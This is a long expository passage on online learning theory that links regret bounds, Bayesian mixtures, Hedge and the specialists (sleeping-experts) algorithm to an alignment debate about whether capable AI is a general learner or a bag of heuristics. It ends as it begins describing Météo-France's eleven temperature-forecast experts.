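# Mixtures of narrow predictors as an implementation of regret-bounded learning

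## Two accounts of capable learning, and what a regret bound promises

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners that predict outcomes one at a time and find out after each prediction how well they did. Its central measure is *regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best member, in hindsight, of a given *comparison class*. The comparison class is a set of predictors, or a set of policies if the learner also acts. A *regret bound* is a proven upper limit on regret. It is useful when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the learner's average shortfall per round then shrinks toward zero.

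Theorists have known of simple algorithms with regret bounds since about 1990. Many of them take a weighted average of the predictions from a pool of predictors, and shift weight toward the predictors with the smallest losses so far. The individual predictors can be crude, narrow or wrong. Researchers disagree about what capable AI systems are like on the inside. Some expect general learners with provable performance, and others expect a collection of narrow rules of thumb. If a collection of narrow rules with the right weights can satisfy a regret bound, both sides may be describing the same systems.

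### General learners and bags of heuristics

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gives the general-learner account in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let people prove that a particular AI design pursues the goals they intended. The starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent. AIXI assigns a weight to every computable environment it might be in, with more weight on simpler ones. It updates these weights based on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

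By construction, AIXI does as well as possible on average over all those environments. Kosoy objects that people live in only one universe, and an agent that does well on average can still do badly there. So she asks for what statisticians call a frequentist guarantee, meaning that the learner must approach optimal performance in every environment of some class. In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts for reward, the usual guarantee of this type is a regret bound.

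Kosoy argues from evolution that real intelligence has such a property. Natural selection shaped humans to gather berries and run away from lions, yet their descendants write code and design rockets. If selection had produced only unrelated tricks, each fitted to one ancestral problem, we would expect humans to be competent at those problems and almost nothing else, whereas a general method would carry over to new ones. This is a decent argument, but it doesn't rule out a middle position. Intelligence could consist of many separate innovations, each of which helps a little over a fairly broad range of tasks, and a large enough stock of them might let humans design rockets without any single core.

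*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an online essay on interpreting neural networks, states the rival account bluntly. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that the network learned from its training data. Examples include a lookup that turns "location of the Eiffel Tower" into "Paris", and a rule that adds five points to "dog" when the features for dog ears and a dog snout are both active. Each layer of a network holds many such heuristics, and later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones.

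"All there is" means that a collection of these rules is a useful model of whatever the network computes, including search and planning. The full title adds that a bag of heuristics is "all you need", meaning that more heuristics, and more ways of combining them, would be enough for artificial general intelligence and beyond. The essay presents this second claim with less confidence. It also quotes Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who wrote four years earlier that systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like a grab bag of heuristics that correlate well with high reward. Shah expected the heuristics to become more general as systems improved, but not to separate naturally into an objective, a world model and a search procedure.

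Some critics of Kosoy's agenda take a similar view of the systems that worry them most, the first AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. They can grant that a sufficiently advanced agent would approximate some mathematical ideal, but they think these first systems will probably be kludges of heuristics, as humans are, and too far from the ideal for theorems about it to help much.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* concedes that the heuristics hypothesis has a weakness, because any computation can be decomposed into simple rules if their number is unlimited. A desktop computer, for example, consists of trivial logic gates but can still run a general-purpose algorithm. Read broadly, the hypothesis is about what a system consists of, while a regret bound is about how well it performs. The two conflict only if one also assumes that narrow parts cannot together satisfy a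 broad guarantee, which Kosoy does not seem to do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it plausible that transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn with the kind of prior the theory needs, one that is rich enough for the real world and computationally tractable.

### The prediction game

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) presents the learning problem as a game of weather forecasting. Every morning, N *experts* each give the learner a number between 0 and 1, and the learner then states a probability of rain. An expert is any predictor whose advice the learner can use, such as a meteorologist, a simulation, or a rule that always answers 0.3. The game does not assume that any of the experts is good.

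The learner then commits to its own forecast p. Let y = 1 if it rains that day and y = 0 if it stays dry. The learner's *loss* is |p − y|, and each expert's loss is calculated the same way from its own forecast. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2 on a wet day and 0.8 on a dry one. The loss is also the probability of being wrong for someone who tosses a biased coin and predicts rain with probability p.

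Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also assume nothing about the weather. Their analysis covers an adversary who has seen every earlier move and chooses both the experts' forecasts and the outcome. No method beats random guessing in the worst case, so the learner can't guarantee low total loss, but it can achieve low regret. If there are not too many experts, a sequence that looks random to the learner will usually look random to them too, so a learner who guesses will do little worse than the best expert. The difficult sequences are the ones with a pattern that some expert has caught, because the learner then has to notice quickly which experts are doing well and copy them.

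This is a large departure from the usual Bayesian setup. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a set of weights over hypotheses, and the standard theory assumes that one of those hypotheses is the true environment. Problems that fit this assumption are called *realizable*. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that no prior can give all environments equal weight, or even include them all, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which limit what any learner can achieve across all possible problems.

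Kosoy adds a computational reason why most real problems are unrealizable. An agent can plan only with hypotheses it has the computing power to simulate, and the real world contains other agents as complex as itself. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation finishes. Theorems that assume one of the hypotheses is true don't cover such problems, but a regret bound for the prediction game does, because it compares the learner only with the best of the experts, even if that expert predicts poorly.

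### The Bayesian mixture bound

Ordinary Bayesian averaging has its own regret bound, with a short proof, but it uses a different loss. If a predictor gave probability q to what actually happened, its *log loss* is −ln q. The loss is 0 if q is 1, 0.69 if q is one half, and 4.6 if q is 1%. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a predictor's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

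Give each expert i a positive prior weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1. Let Pᵢ(t) be the probability that expert i gave to the first t outcomes taken together, with Pᵢ(0) = 1. Define

M(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + w_N P_N(t).

A *mixture* predicts with the weighted average of its experts' predictions. After t − 1 rounds, Bayes' rule sets the current weight of expert i to wᵢPᵢ(t − 1) / M(t − 1). The probability the mixture gives to outcome t is the sum, over all experts, of each expert's current weight times its probability for outcome t. Since multiplying Pᵢ(t − 1) by expert i's probability for outcome t gives Pᵢ(t), the sum is M(t) / M(t − 1).

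Now multiply these ratios over all T rounds. Every intermediate term cancels, which leaves M(T) / M(0), and M(0) = 1. So the mixture gives the whole sequence probability M(T). This is a sum of terms none of which is negative, so it is at least as large as any single one of them. For every expert k,

M(T) ≥ wₖPₖ(T).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

**total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of expert k + ln(1/wₖ).**

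The derivation assumes nothing about where the outcomes came from, so the inequality holds on every sequence. It also holds for every expert, including whichever turns out to be best. The extra term does not depend on T. With 1,000 experts of equal weight, the mixture's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however many rounds are played.

Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who always puts the chance of rain at 90% and one who always puts it at 20%. Its first forecast is 55%. After it rains, the weights become 0.82 and 0.18, and the second forecast is 77%. If it rains again, the mixture has given the two wet days a joint probability of 0.425, compared with 0.81 from the better forecaster. Their total log losses are 0.86 and 0.21, a gap of 0.65. With more rain, the gap approaches ln 2, about 0.69, but never exceeds it.

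Unequal priors let a learner keep a very large pool and still have low regret against the members it weighted heavily at the start. AIXI's prior is the extreme case. It gives a program of n bits a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so the mixture's total log loss over the entire future exceeds that of a 1,000-bit program by at most about 693 units. Nobody can compute this mixture. Still, the ideal agent of the general-learner account already averages over a pool, although its hypotheses are not narrow, since each describes a whole world.

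In a continuous family of hypotheses, no single member has positive weight, so ln(1/w) is infinite. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) gives a version of the bound that covers this case. For any distribution over the hypotheses, the mixture's loss exceeds the average loss under that distribution by at most that distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

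### Hedge

Log loss suits predictors that state probabilities. The costs of a wrong call or a bad trade have a different form, and for these the standard tool is *Hedge*, also called exponential weights. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of textbook notes, credits the method to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls its small regret "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning". The algorithm works for any losses between 0 and 1:

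1. Give all N experts the weight 1/N.
2. On each round, follow an expert drawn at random according to the weights.
3. When the losses arrive, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

The number η is the learning rate. If η = 1 and the losses are log losses, step 3 is exactly Bayes' rule, as *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) notes. Hedge thus generalizes Bayesian updating by making the sensitivity to evidence adjustable and by allowing losses that don't come from probabilities.

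The proof extends as well. Put e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is expert i's total loss, in the place of Pᵢ(T). The same cancellation shows that a quantity called the mix loss, which is −(1/η) times the logarithm of the weighted average of e^(−η × loss), adds up over the game to no more than Lₖ + (ln N)/η. Hedge's expected loss on a round is slightly larger than the mix loss, since it is the plain weighted average of the experts' losses. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* calls the difference the mixability gap. For losses in [0, 1], a textbook inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma holds the gap to at most η/8 per round. Therefore

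expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the price of moving too slowly toward good experts, and the second is the price of overreacting to a few rounds of luck. They balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

**expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).**

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186 units, or under 0.02 per round. Increasing the number of experts to a million raises it only to 263. Running for four times as many rounds doubles the total bound and halves the average per round. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* uses a simpler argument to prove a bound twice as large, √(2T ln N), and leaves the tighter one as an exercise.

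Little improvement is possible in the worst case. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that in the rain game the regret of the best possible strategy approaches √((T/2) ln N) as N and T grow. They proved the lower bound using experts whose forecasts are coin flips. Regret can be much lower when some expert is good. If the algorithm knows the best expert's total loss L in advance, it can hold its regret to √(L ln N) + ½ log₂ N. For example, if the best of 1,000 forecasters loses a total of 100 units, regret is at most about 31, regardless of the number of days. If the algorithm doesn't know L, it can guess a value and restart with a larger one whenever the guess proves too low, which increases the regret bound by a small constant factor.

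For some losses, called "mixable" and including log loss, a learner can remove the mixability gap by combining the predictions in the right way. The bound is then a constant multiple of ln N and does not depend on T, as *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) explains in its review of these losses. Hedge also works with an unequal prior, as the Bayesian mixture does. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) uses this to analyze elaborate forecasting strategies, treating them as mixtures over a larger set of experts with a suitable prior and applying the standard bound.

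### The compatibility argument and its three claims

A regret bound limits a system's total loss but puts no condition on its parts. The Bayesian mixture and Hedge satisfy their bounds whatever the experts are, so the experts can be lookup tables, rules of thumb or habits. A system can therefore consist entirely of narrow predictors and a *selection rule*, which decides how much each predictor counts on a given round, and still be a general learner in the regret sense. Finding that a system is a collection of heuristics is not, by itself, evidence that it lacks a regret bound.

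That much is right. But people who find the argument attractive may be accepting any of three different claims:

- Some mixtures of narrow predictors provably meet regret bounds.
- Any heuristic ensemble with competent selection meets one.
- Meeting a regret bound is what the general-learner account asks for.

The claim about *some* mixtures is a theorem, at least for experts that predict on every round. Many narrow rules give no useful prediction on most rounds, and experts that may abstain, called *specialists*, need a separate proof.

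The claim about *any* ensemble is much shakier. A *heuristic ensemble* is a system whose output combines many narrow rules, with or without a proved selection rule, and the claim depends on what "competent" means. Always trusting the expert with the best record so far seems competent, and Hedge becomes this policy as η goes to infinity. But the policy can fail badly even with two experts, A and B. In the first round A loses half a unit and B loses nothing. From then on, whichever expert is ahead loses 1 and the other loses 0. The lead changes after each of these rounds, so a learner who follows the leader loses 1 every time. After 10,000 rounds this learner has lost about 10,000 units, while each expert has lost about 5,000. Hedge's regret on the same sequence is at most 59. One could define competent selection as selection that keeps regret low, but then the claim would be true by definition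 and wouldn't help anyone assess a particular system.

Neural networks raise a more basic difficulty, because Hedge needs a prediction from each expert and a loss for each prediction. The dog-ears rule in an image classifier makes no prediction of its own. It passes a number to later rules, and nobody computes a separate loss for it. Training adjusts all the rules together and then usually stops. We would need experiments to find out whether anything in a trained network does the job of Hedge's weights.

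The third claim, about what the general-learner account requires, has a problem because regret is relative to a comparison class, and low regret is easy to achieve against a poor one. Suppose the class is 1,000 forecasters who are each wrong four days in ten. A learner can have almost no regret against them and still be wrong four days in ten. A learner who always answers 0.5 has learned nothing, but it has zero regret if every forecaster in the class also always answers 0.5.

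A richer class of experts can contain a better predictor, but it also raises the regret bound. If the class has one expert for each of the 2^10,000 possible weather records over 10,000 days, one of them is certain to be perfect. The Hedge bound is then about 5,900 units, which is worse than the 5,000 one would lose by flipping coins. Useful classes lie somewhere in between, and the difficulty with them is often computation. Moving from a thousand experts to a trillion only doubles the bound, from 186 to 372, but a learner that runs every expert on every round must do a billion times as much work. Another way to enrich the class is to include sequences of experts, so that the standard of comparison can change over time. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* reports regret of order √(Tm ln(NT)) against sequences with m changes. The algorithm achieves this by keeping every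 weight above zero, so that an expert can recover after a long bad spell.

Kosoy's account also covers agents that act, which raises problems absent from the rain game. In that game, a bad forecast adds at most one unit of loss, and the next morning is a new round. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a pair of environments in which the first action determines the agent's state forever. In one, action A leads to a good state and action B to a bad one; in the other, the outcomes are reversed. No agent can have low regret in both, so no useful regret bound exists for any class that contains both, including AIXI's class of all computable environments. Kosoy calls such irreversible mistakes traps.

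Excluding traps does not restore guarantees as strong as the mixture bound's. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only after the agent types the right 30-bit password, with unlimited attempts. A Bayesian predictor that gives every possible password equal weight incurs at most ln(2³⁰), or about 21, more units of log loss than an expert who knows the answer. An agent that has to find the password by typing needs about half a billion attempts on average. Ordinary regret also doesn't account for how a different policy would have changed the behavior of other agents who were watching.

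So Kosoy wants more than just any regret bound. She wants one against a class rich enough to describe the real world, for an agent that acts in it, using a feasible amount of computation. Some evidence suggests that low regret on demanding enough tasks requires general structure. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent with low average-case regret across tasks under uncertainty must have a world model and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. If the agent is built from heuristics, some of them must together amount to a world model. Hedge over a thousand constant forecasters also has low regret, but it has no model of the weather. The two cases differ in their tasks and in the standard of comparison, and without knowing both, we can infer very little from a regret bound about how general a learner is.

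## Rules that may abstain: the specialists algorithm of 1997

The Bayesian mixture bound compares the learner with experts that predict on every round, but narrow rules predict only on some rounds. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of sorting news articles into categories such as politics, sports and weather, with one simple rule per word. A rule for the word "goalkeeper" is useful only on the few articles that contain it. A real vocabulary yields around 100,000 such rules, and perhaps none of them applies to every article. In that case no rule has a total loss over the whole sequence, so there is no best expert to compare the learner with.

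Making each rule predict 0.5 whenever it doesn't apply lets the old theorem work again, but the resulting guarantee is weak. Suppose that, in a string of bits, rule A applies only to every fourth bit and rule B only to the other three, and each gives probability 0.9 to what actually happens. Over 400 bits, A has a log loss of 218 and B a log loss of 101. An ordinary Bayesian mixture soon puts nearly all its weight on B, so it predicts about 0.5 on every fourth bit, even though A predicts those bits well. Its total loss is about 102, while a learner that used whichever rule applied would have a loss of 42.

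Freund and colleagues let the rules abstain instead. They call a specialist *awake* on rounds when it makes a prediction and *asleep* on rounds when it abstains.

### The game and the algorithm

Each round of their game has five steps:

1. An adversary chooses which specialists are awake.
2. The adversary chooses a prediction for each awake specialist.
3. The learner sees these predictions and makes its own.
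4. The adversary chooses the outcome.
5. The learner and the awake specialists incur their losses. Sleeping specialists incur none.

As in the rain game, the analysis assumes nothing about the adversary's choices, which now include the pattern of waking.

Freund and colleagues call their algorithm for log loss *SBayes*. It starts with positive prior weights on the specialists that sum to 1. On each round, it predicts with the weighted average of the awake specialists' predictions. After seeing the outcome, it multiplies each awake specialist's weight by the probability that specialist gave the outcome, then divides by the probability *SBayes* gave it. Sleeping specialists keep their weights.

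Suppose four specialists have weights of 0.25 each, and two are awake. One predicts that the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, so the learner predicts their weighted average, 0.6. If the bit is a 1, the first specialist's weight becomes 0.25 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375 and the second's becomes 0.25 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.125. Together they still have half the total weight. Weight moves only among the awake specialists, toward those that predicted better than the learner, so a sleeping specialist's weight doesn't change.

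### The theorem and its proof

The guarantee compares the learner with any fixed distribution u over the specialists. Let wᵢ(t) be the algorithm's weight on specialist i before round t. Let ℓ(t) be the learner's log loss on that round and ℓᵢ(t) the loss of specialist i. Let U(t) be the sum of uᵢ over the specialists awake on round t. The *relative entropy*, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

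D(u‖w) = sum over i of uᵢ ln(uᵢ/wᵢ).

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Theorem 1 of Freund and colleagues states that, for every u and every sequence of moves by the adversary,

**sum over t of U(t)ℓ(t) ≤ sum over t of [sum over awake i of uᵢℓᵢ(t)] + D(u‖w(1)).**

The proof follows the relative entropy through a single round. By definition,

D(u‖w(t)) − D(u‖w(t+1)) = sum over i of uᵢ ln(wᵢ(t+1)/wᵢ(t)).

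A sleeping specialist's weight doesn't change, so its ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. For an awake specialist, the ratio is the probability it gave to the outcome divided by the probability the learner gave to it. The logarithm of that ratio is ℓ(t) − ℓᵢ(t). So the relative entropy falls in round t by exactly

U(t)ℓ(t) − sum over awake i of uᵢℓᵢ(t).

If the learner does worse than the comparison distribution on some round, its weights move toward that distribution by the same amount, measured in relative entropy. When we sum over all rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total fall in relative entropy is D(u‖w(1)) − D(u‖w(T+1)). This is at most D(u‖w(1)), since relative entropy is never negative. Rearranging gives the theorem.

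For a bound against a single specialist k, put all of u on k. Then U(t) is 1 when k is awake and 0 when it is asleep, and the relative entropy is ln(1/wₖ(1)). So

**learner's loss while k is awake ≤ k's loss while awake + ln(1/wₖ(1)).**

The extra term is the same as for an expert that predicts on every round. The bound holds for all specialists at once, counting only the rounds on which each one predicts.

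Very little of this proof is specific to Bayes' rule. Freund and colleagues show that any learning algorithm whose regret bound is proved by tracking relative entropy in this way can be adapted to specialists. They give versions for absolute loss, which suits the rain game, and for squared error.

### Treating a sleeping expert as agreeing

Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, reach the same guarantee for every mixable loss, and their work contains a device that makes the result almost obvious. The device is to suppose that a sleeping expert makes the same prediction as the learner. This sounds circular, since the learner's prediction is supposed to be an average of the experts' predictions. But let a be the joint weight of the awake experts and m their weighted average. The learner's prediction p has to satisfy

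p = a × m + (1 − a) × p,

and if a is positive, the only solution is p = m. The learner should average the awake experts and ignore the rest, which is what SBayes does.

Every expert now has a prediction on every round, so the ordinary Bayesian mixture bound applies. While an expert is asleep, its loss equals the learner's, so those rounds cancel when the two losses are compared. Bayes' rule also leaves the sleeping expert's weight unchanged, because the expert gave the outcome the same probability as the mixture did. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, concede that this construction may look like a kludge. They liken it to abstaining in an election, which in effect endorses the voters' choice.

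*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* applies the device to growing pools of experts. A new expert enters with the weight it would have if it had agreed with the learner on every earlier round. For log loss, the learner's regret against it from then on is at most the logarithm of the number of experts that have arrived by the end. A system can therefore add new heuristics late and keep a regret guarantee without restarting.

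For the bounded losses that Hedge handles, abstention creates a tuning problem. If Hedge reweights only the awake experts, its expected regret against a specialist that is awake on n rounds is at most (ln N)/η + ηn/8. The best learning rate η depends on n, which differs between specialists. With 1,000 specialists and η tuned for 10,000 rounds, the bound for a specialist awake on only 100 rounds is 94 units. This is nearly worthless, because no predictor can lose more than 100 units in 100 rounds. With η tuned for 100 rounds, the bound would be 19.

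Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, solve this with an algorithm that has no learning rate to tune. It weights each expert according to the learner's regret against that expert. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret bound is the square root of the absolute difference between the learner's loss and the expert's, summed over rounds. Rounds in which the expert sleeps add nothing to this sum, so an expert that is rarely awake gets a small bound.

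### A specialist for every fourth bit

Suppose 1,000 specialists have equal prior weights. One is awake only on every fourth bit, when it gives probability 0.9 to a 1. Every fourth bit is a 1. The other 999 specialists can be anything.

Over 400 bits, this specialist makes 100 predictions. Each has a log loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 *nats* (the unit of log loss under the natural logarithm), for a total of 10.5 nats. The specialist's prior weight of 1/1,000 adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the bound on the mixture's loss. The mixture therefore loses at most 17.4 nats on those 100 bits, whereas predicting 0.5 every time would lose 69.3.

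The bound is nearly exact in some cases. Suppose the other 999 specialists are awake on the same bits and always predict 0.5. The mixture's first prediction is then barely above 0.5. Each 1 multiplies the good specialist's odds against the rest by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so it has more than half the weight after twelve rounds awake. The mixture's total loss is 17.4 nats. Almost all of the extra 6.9 nats comes from the early rounds, when most of the weight was still on the other specialists.

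### Representing many full experts with a few specialists

The single-specialist bound covers only part of the sequence, but the general theorem can cover all of it when u is spread over several specialists. A small pool of narrow rules can therefore compete with a vast number of predictors that answer on every round, even though none of those predictors is in the pool.

Freund and colleagues illustrate this with lookup tables that predict the next bit from the last k bits. If k is 10, there are 1,024 contexts. Each table assigns a 0 or a 1 to every context, so there are 2^1,024 tables, a number with 309 digits. No computer could store a weight for each. Instead, the learner can use 2,048 specialists, one for every pair of a context and a bit. Each is awake only when the last ten bits match its context, and it then predicts its own bit. Only two specialists are awake on each round, so predicting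 and updating are both quick.

To compare the learner with a particular table, spread u evenly over the 1,024 specialists that make the same choices as the table. Exactly one of them is awake on any round, so U(t) is always 1/1,024. They are half of the pool, and so the relative entropy from a uniform prior is ln 2. For log loss, multiplying the theorem through by 1,024 gives

learner's total loss ≤ table's total loss + 1,024 ln 2.

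The extra term is about 710 nats, which is also the logarithm of the number of tables. The 2,048 specialists thus have the same guarantee as a Bayesian mixture of all 2^1,024 tables. (Freund and colleagues do the calculation for absolute loss and find the same match.)

The method extends to decision graphs. A decision graph is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests whose branches may merge again. Pruning it means stopping at an earlier node and using the prediction attached to that node, and the number of prunings can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Freund and colleagues give each edge a specialist, which is awake when the input's path uses that edge and makes the prediction attached to the node the edge leads to. If the graph has m edges and the best pruning ends in k of them, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the pruning by at most k ln(m/k). For a graph with 1,000 edges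 and a best pruning that ends in 20 of them, the bound is 78 nats.

These constructions are the best support so far for the idea that narrow rules and general learning are compatible. A specialist for a single context is about as narrow as a rule can be, yet the pool provably competes with any table. But somebody had to design the pool so that, for every table, exactly one matching specialist is awake on each round. A collection of heuristics that leaves gaps has no such guarantee. The penalty also grows with the number of specialists needed to cover every context. With 1,024 contexts, the learner needs thousands of bits before the guarantee is useful.

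### The cost of a changing best expert

Specialists can also represent a best expert that changes over time. Freund and colleagues make a separate copy of each ordinary expert for every possible stretch of rounds, and each copy is awake only during its stretch. If the best expert changes ten times, eleven of these copies represent the sequence. There are infinitely many copies, but the calculation simplifies so that the algorithm needs only one running weight per ordinary expert.

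Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth had already found a simpler method, called *Fixed Share*. After each Bayesian update, the algorithm takes a small fraction α of every expert's weight and divides it equally among all N experts. This keeps every weight at α/N or more, so experts can recover from bad spells. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* derives the bound by showing that Fixed Share is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over all sequences of experts, with a prior that favors few switches. Against any sequence with k switches in T rounds, the log-loss regret is at most

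(k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α)).

With 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and 10 switches, the best α is about 0.001 and the bound is 155 nats. Identifying the first expert adds 6.9 nats, as usual. Each switch adds about 13.8, half for identifying the new expert and half for identifying when the switch happens. The remaining 10 nats come from moving weight around on the rounds when no switch was needed. About 10^66 sequences have exactly 10 switches, and the algorithm competes with all of them using 1,000 weights.

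The best α depends on T and k, which the learner usually doesn't know. Setting α to 1/t on round t requires neither and raises the bound only to (k + 1)(ln N + ln T), or 177 nats in the same example.

Fixed Share has to identify an expert from scratch at every switch, even when the same few keep returning. Koolen and colleagues lower the bound with specialists that each pair an expert with a pattern of waking and sleeping. With a million experts and 100 switches among just three of them in 10,000 rounds, their bound is about 1,230 nats, compared with 1,955 for Fixed Share. A Bayesian mixture over all such sequences would lower the bound to about 707 nats, but computing it is NP-hard. The specialists avoid this computation because they don't coordinate, but as a result each switch adds to the bound twice, once for the specialist that falls asleep and again for the one that wakes.

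### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for any pattern of waking, so designers can't use it to find a good one. This gap is serious because the wake-up condition can be the most valuable part of a rule. The rule "give probability 0.9 to a 1" is useless for bits in general, but the specialist in the example succeeds with it because it is awake on the right bits. A designer who is unsure when a rule applies can include many copies of it with different conditions. With 1,000 conditions for each of 1,000 rules, the extra loss only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, but the learner has to check up to a million conditions per round. Designers can also fit the wake-up condition to the task, as *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) does for weather models.

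SBayes also does badly on rounds when no awake specialist predicts well. If every awake specialist gives 1% probability to what happens, so does the learner, and it loses 4.6 nats. If no specialist is awake, SBayes can't make a prediction. The natural fix is to add a fallback specialist that is always awake and always predicts 0.5. If the fallback has half the prior weight, the learner's total loss is never more than 0.7 nats above the fallback's, and the bound against each other specialist rises by the same amount.

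However, this limits only the total loss. If the fallback is the only other expert awake when the fourth-bit specialist is, it loses nearly all its weight to that specialist. Bad specialists that wake only on the other bits keep their weight because they are asleep during those rounds. When they wake, they outweigh the fallback, and the learner can lose about 52 nats more than a coin-flipper before it recovers. Losses on one kind of round can therefore cancel all the gains from another. A separate fallback for each kind of round would prevent this, but the designer would have to know the kinds in advance.

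SBayes also never combines evidence. Suppose 0s and 1s are equally common, and two awake specialists each give a 1 probability 0.9, based on clues that are independent once the bit is fixed. Together the clues justify odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. SBayes predicts 0.9, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the learner only with single specialists and fixed mixtures of them. The image-classifier rules for dog ears and dog snouts each add points to the same total, so a guarantee for specialists doesn't automatically apply to heuristics like these.

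### Stronger standards and computational hardness

One might want the learner to compete on all rounds with the best way of choosing among the experts that are awake. A simple way to choose is to fix a ranking of the experts and always follow the highest-ranked one that is awake. *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts* (Kanade and Steinke, 2012) gives the example of a website that has to pick an advertisement from those currently available, where the goal is to do about as well as the best ranking of all its advertisements in hindsight.

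SBayes doesn't guarantee this. A ranking that puts A above B uses B only when A is asleep. The specialist bound for B covers all of B's waking rounds together, so the learner can do badly on the rounds when A is asleep and make up for it on the rounds when both are awake.

With unlimited computing power, the learner can solve the problem by running Hedge with every ranking as an expert. Twenty actions have about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, but the regret bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, and over 10,000 rounds the bound is 460 units. The obstacle is the computation needed to maintain so many weights. Kanade and Steinke show that an efficient algorithm with low regret against the best ranking would also solve the famous open problem of learning *DNF formulas* efficiently from random examples.

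A DNF formula is an "or" of several "ands", such as "(a and b) or (c and not d)". It is a small collection of narrow rules, and it is true if any of them applies. In 1984, Leslie Valiant posed the problem of learning such formulas, in which the learner has to find, with high probability and in a reasonable time, a predictor that is nearly always right. For formulas with n variables, the best algorithm Kanade and Steinke cite takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

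Their proof represents an "or" formula as a ranking of actions. For each input bit, they create one action available when the bit is on and another available when it is off. One further action is always available. Choosing it means predicting "false", and choosing any other action means predicting "true". To represent "bit 1 is on or bit 3 is off", they rank the two matching actions first, then the always-available action, then everything else. The highest-ranked available action then predicts "true" exactly when the formula is true. An efficient learner that competes with the best ranking would therefore compete with the best "or" formula, even on data that no such formula fits perfectly. Earlier work had shown that this ability is enough to learn DNF formulas.

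Nobody has proved that learning DNF formulas is hard, but *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) lists several assumptions that would each imply it. One is that no efficient algorithm can certify that typical random logic formulas of a certain kind have no solution. Assumptions like these can turn out to be false. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, OpenAI and Anthropic each say that one of their AI models has disproved a different assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely.

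The hardness depends on a link between which actions are available and how good they are. Kanade and Steinke cite efficient algorithms for cases where either the payoffs or the available actions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, independently of the other. *Second-Order Bounds for Sleeping Experts* finds that if either the losses or the availability is random, the best ranking and the best fixed mixture have the same expected loss. However, one expects useful heuristics to have such a link, since a good rule applies when it is likely to be right. Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets*, offer efficient algorithms for this harder case, but their regret bounds against the best ranking are only approximate.

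Even the weaker guarantee, against each specialist on its own waking rounds, becomes computationally hard to achieve when there are too many specialists to list. Kale, Lee and Pál (2015), in *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, study a learner that chooses a route through a network every day while some of the roads are closed. Each route is a specialist, awake when all its roads are open. The algorithm of Freund and colleagues has low regret here, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network because the number of routes can. Efficient algorithms with low regret exist if no road ever closes, but Kale and colleagues prove that an efficient low-regret algorithm that handles closures would again make DNF formulas efficiently learnable, even if each day's closures and travel times come from a single fixed distribution.

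## Weather forecasts: biased models woken when they are needed

The specialists theorem leaves open who should decide when a specialist wakes. Météo-France, the French weather service, faces this problem with its temperature forecasts. Some forecasts in its pool are wrong on most days but very useful on a few, and nobody knows in advance which.

### Eleven forecasts of one temperature

Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, combine eleven experts, each of which forecasts the temperature two meters above the ground at a given weather station:

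- Three are the raw outputs of physical simulations: AROME, a fine-grained regional model, and the global models ARPEGE and IFS.
- Three are corrected versions of these, in which a machine-learning method has removed each model's systematic errors at each station.
- Five are quantiles (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) from PEARP, which runs ARPEGE many times to show the range of possible outcomes.

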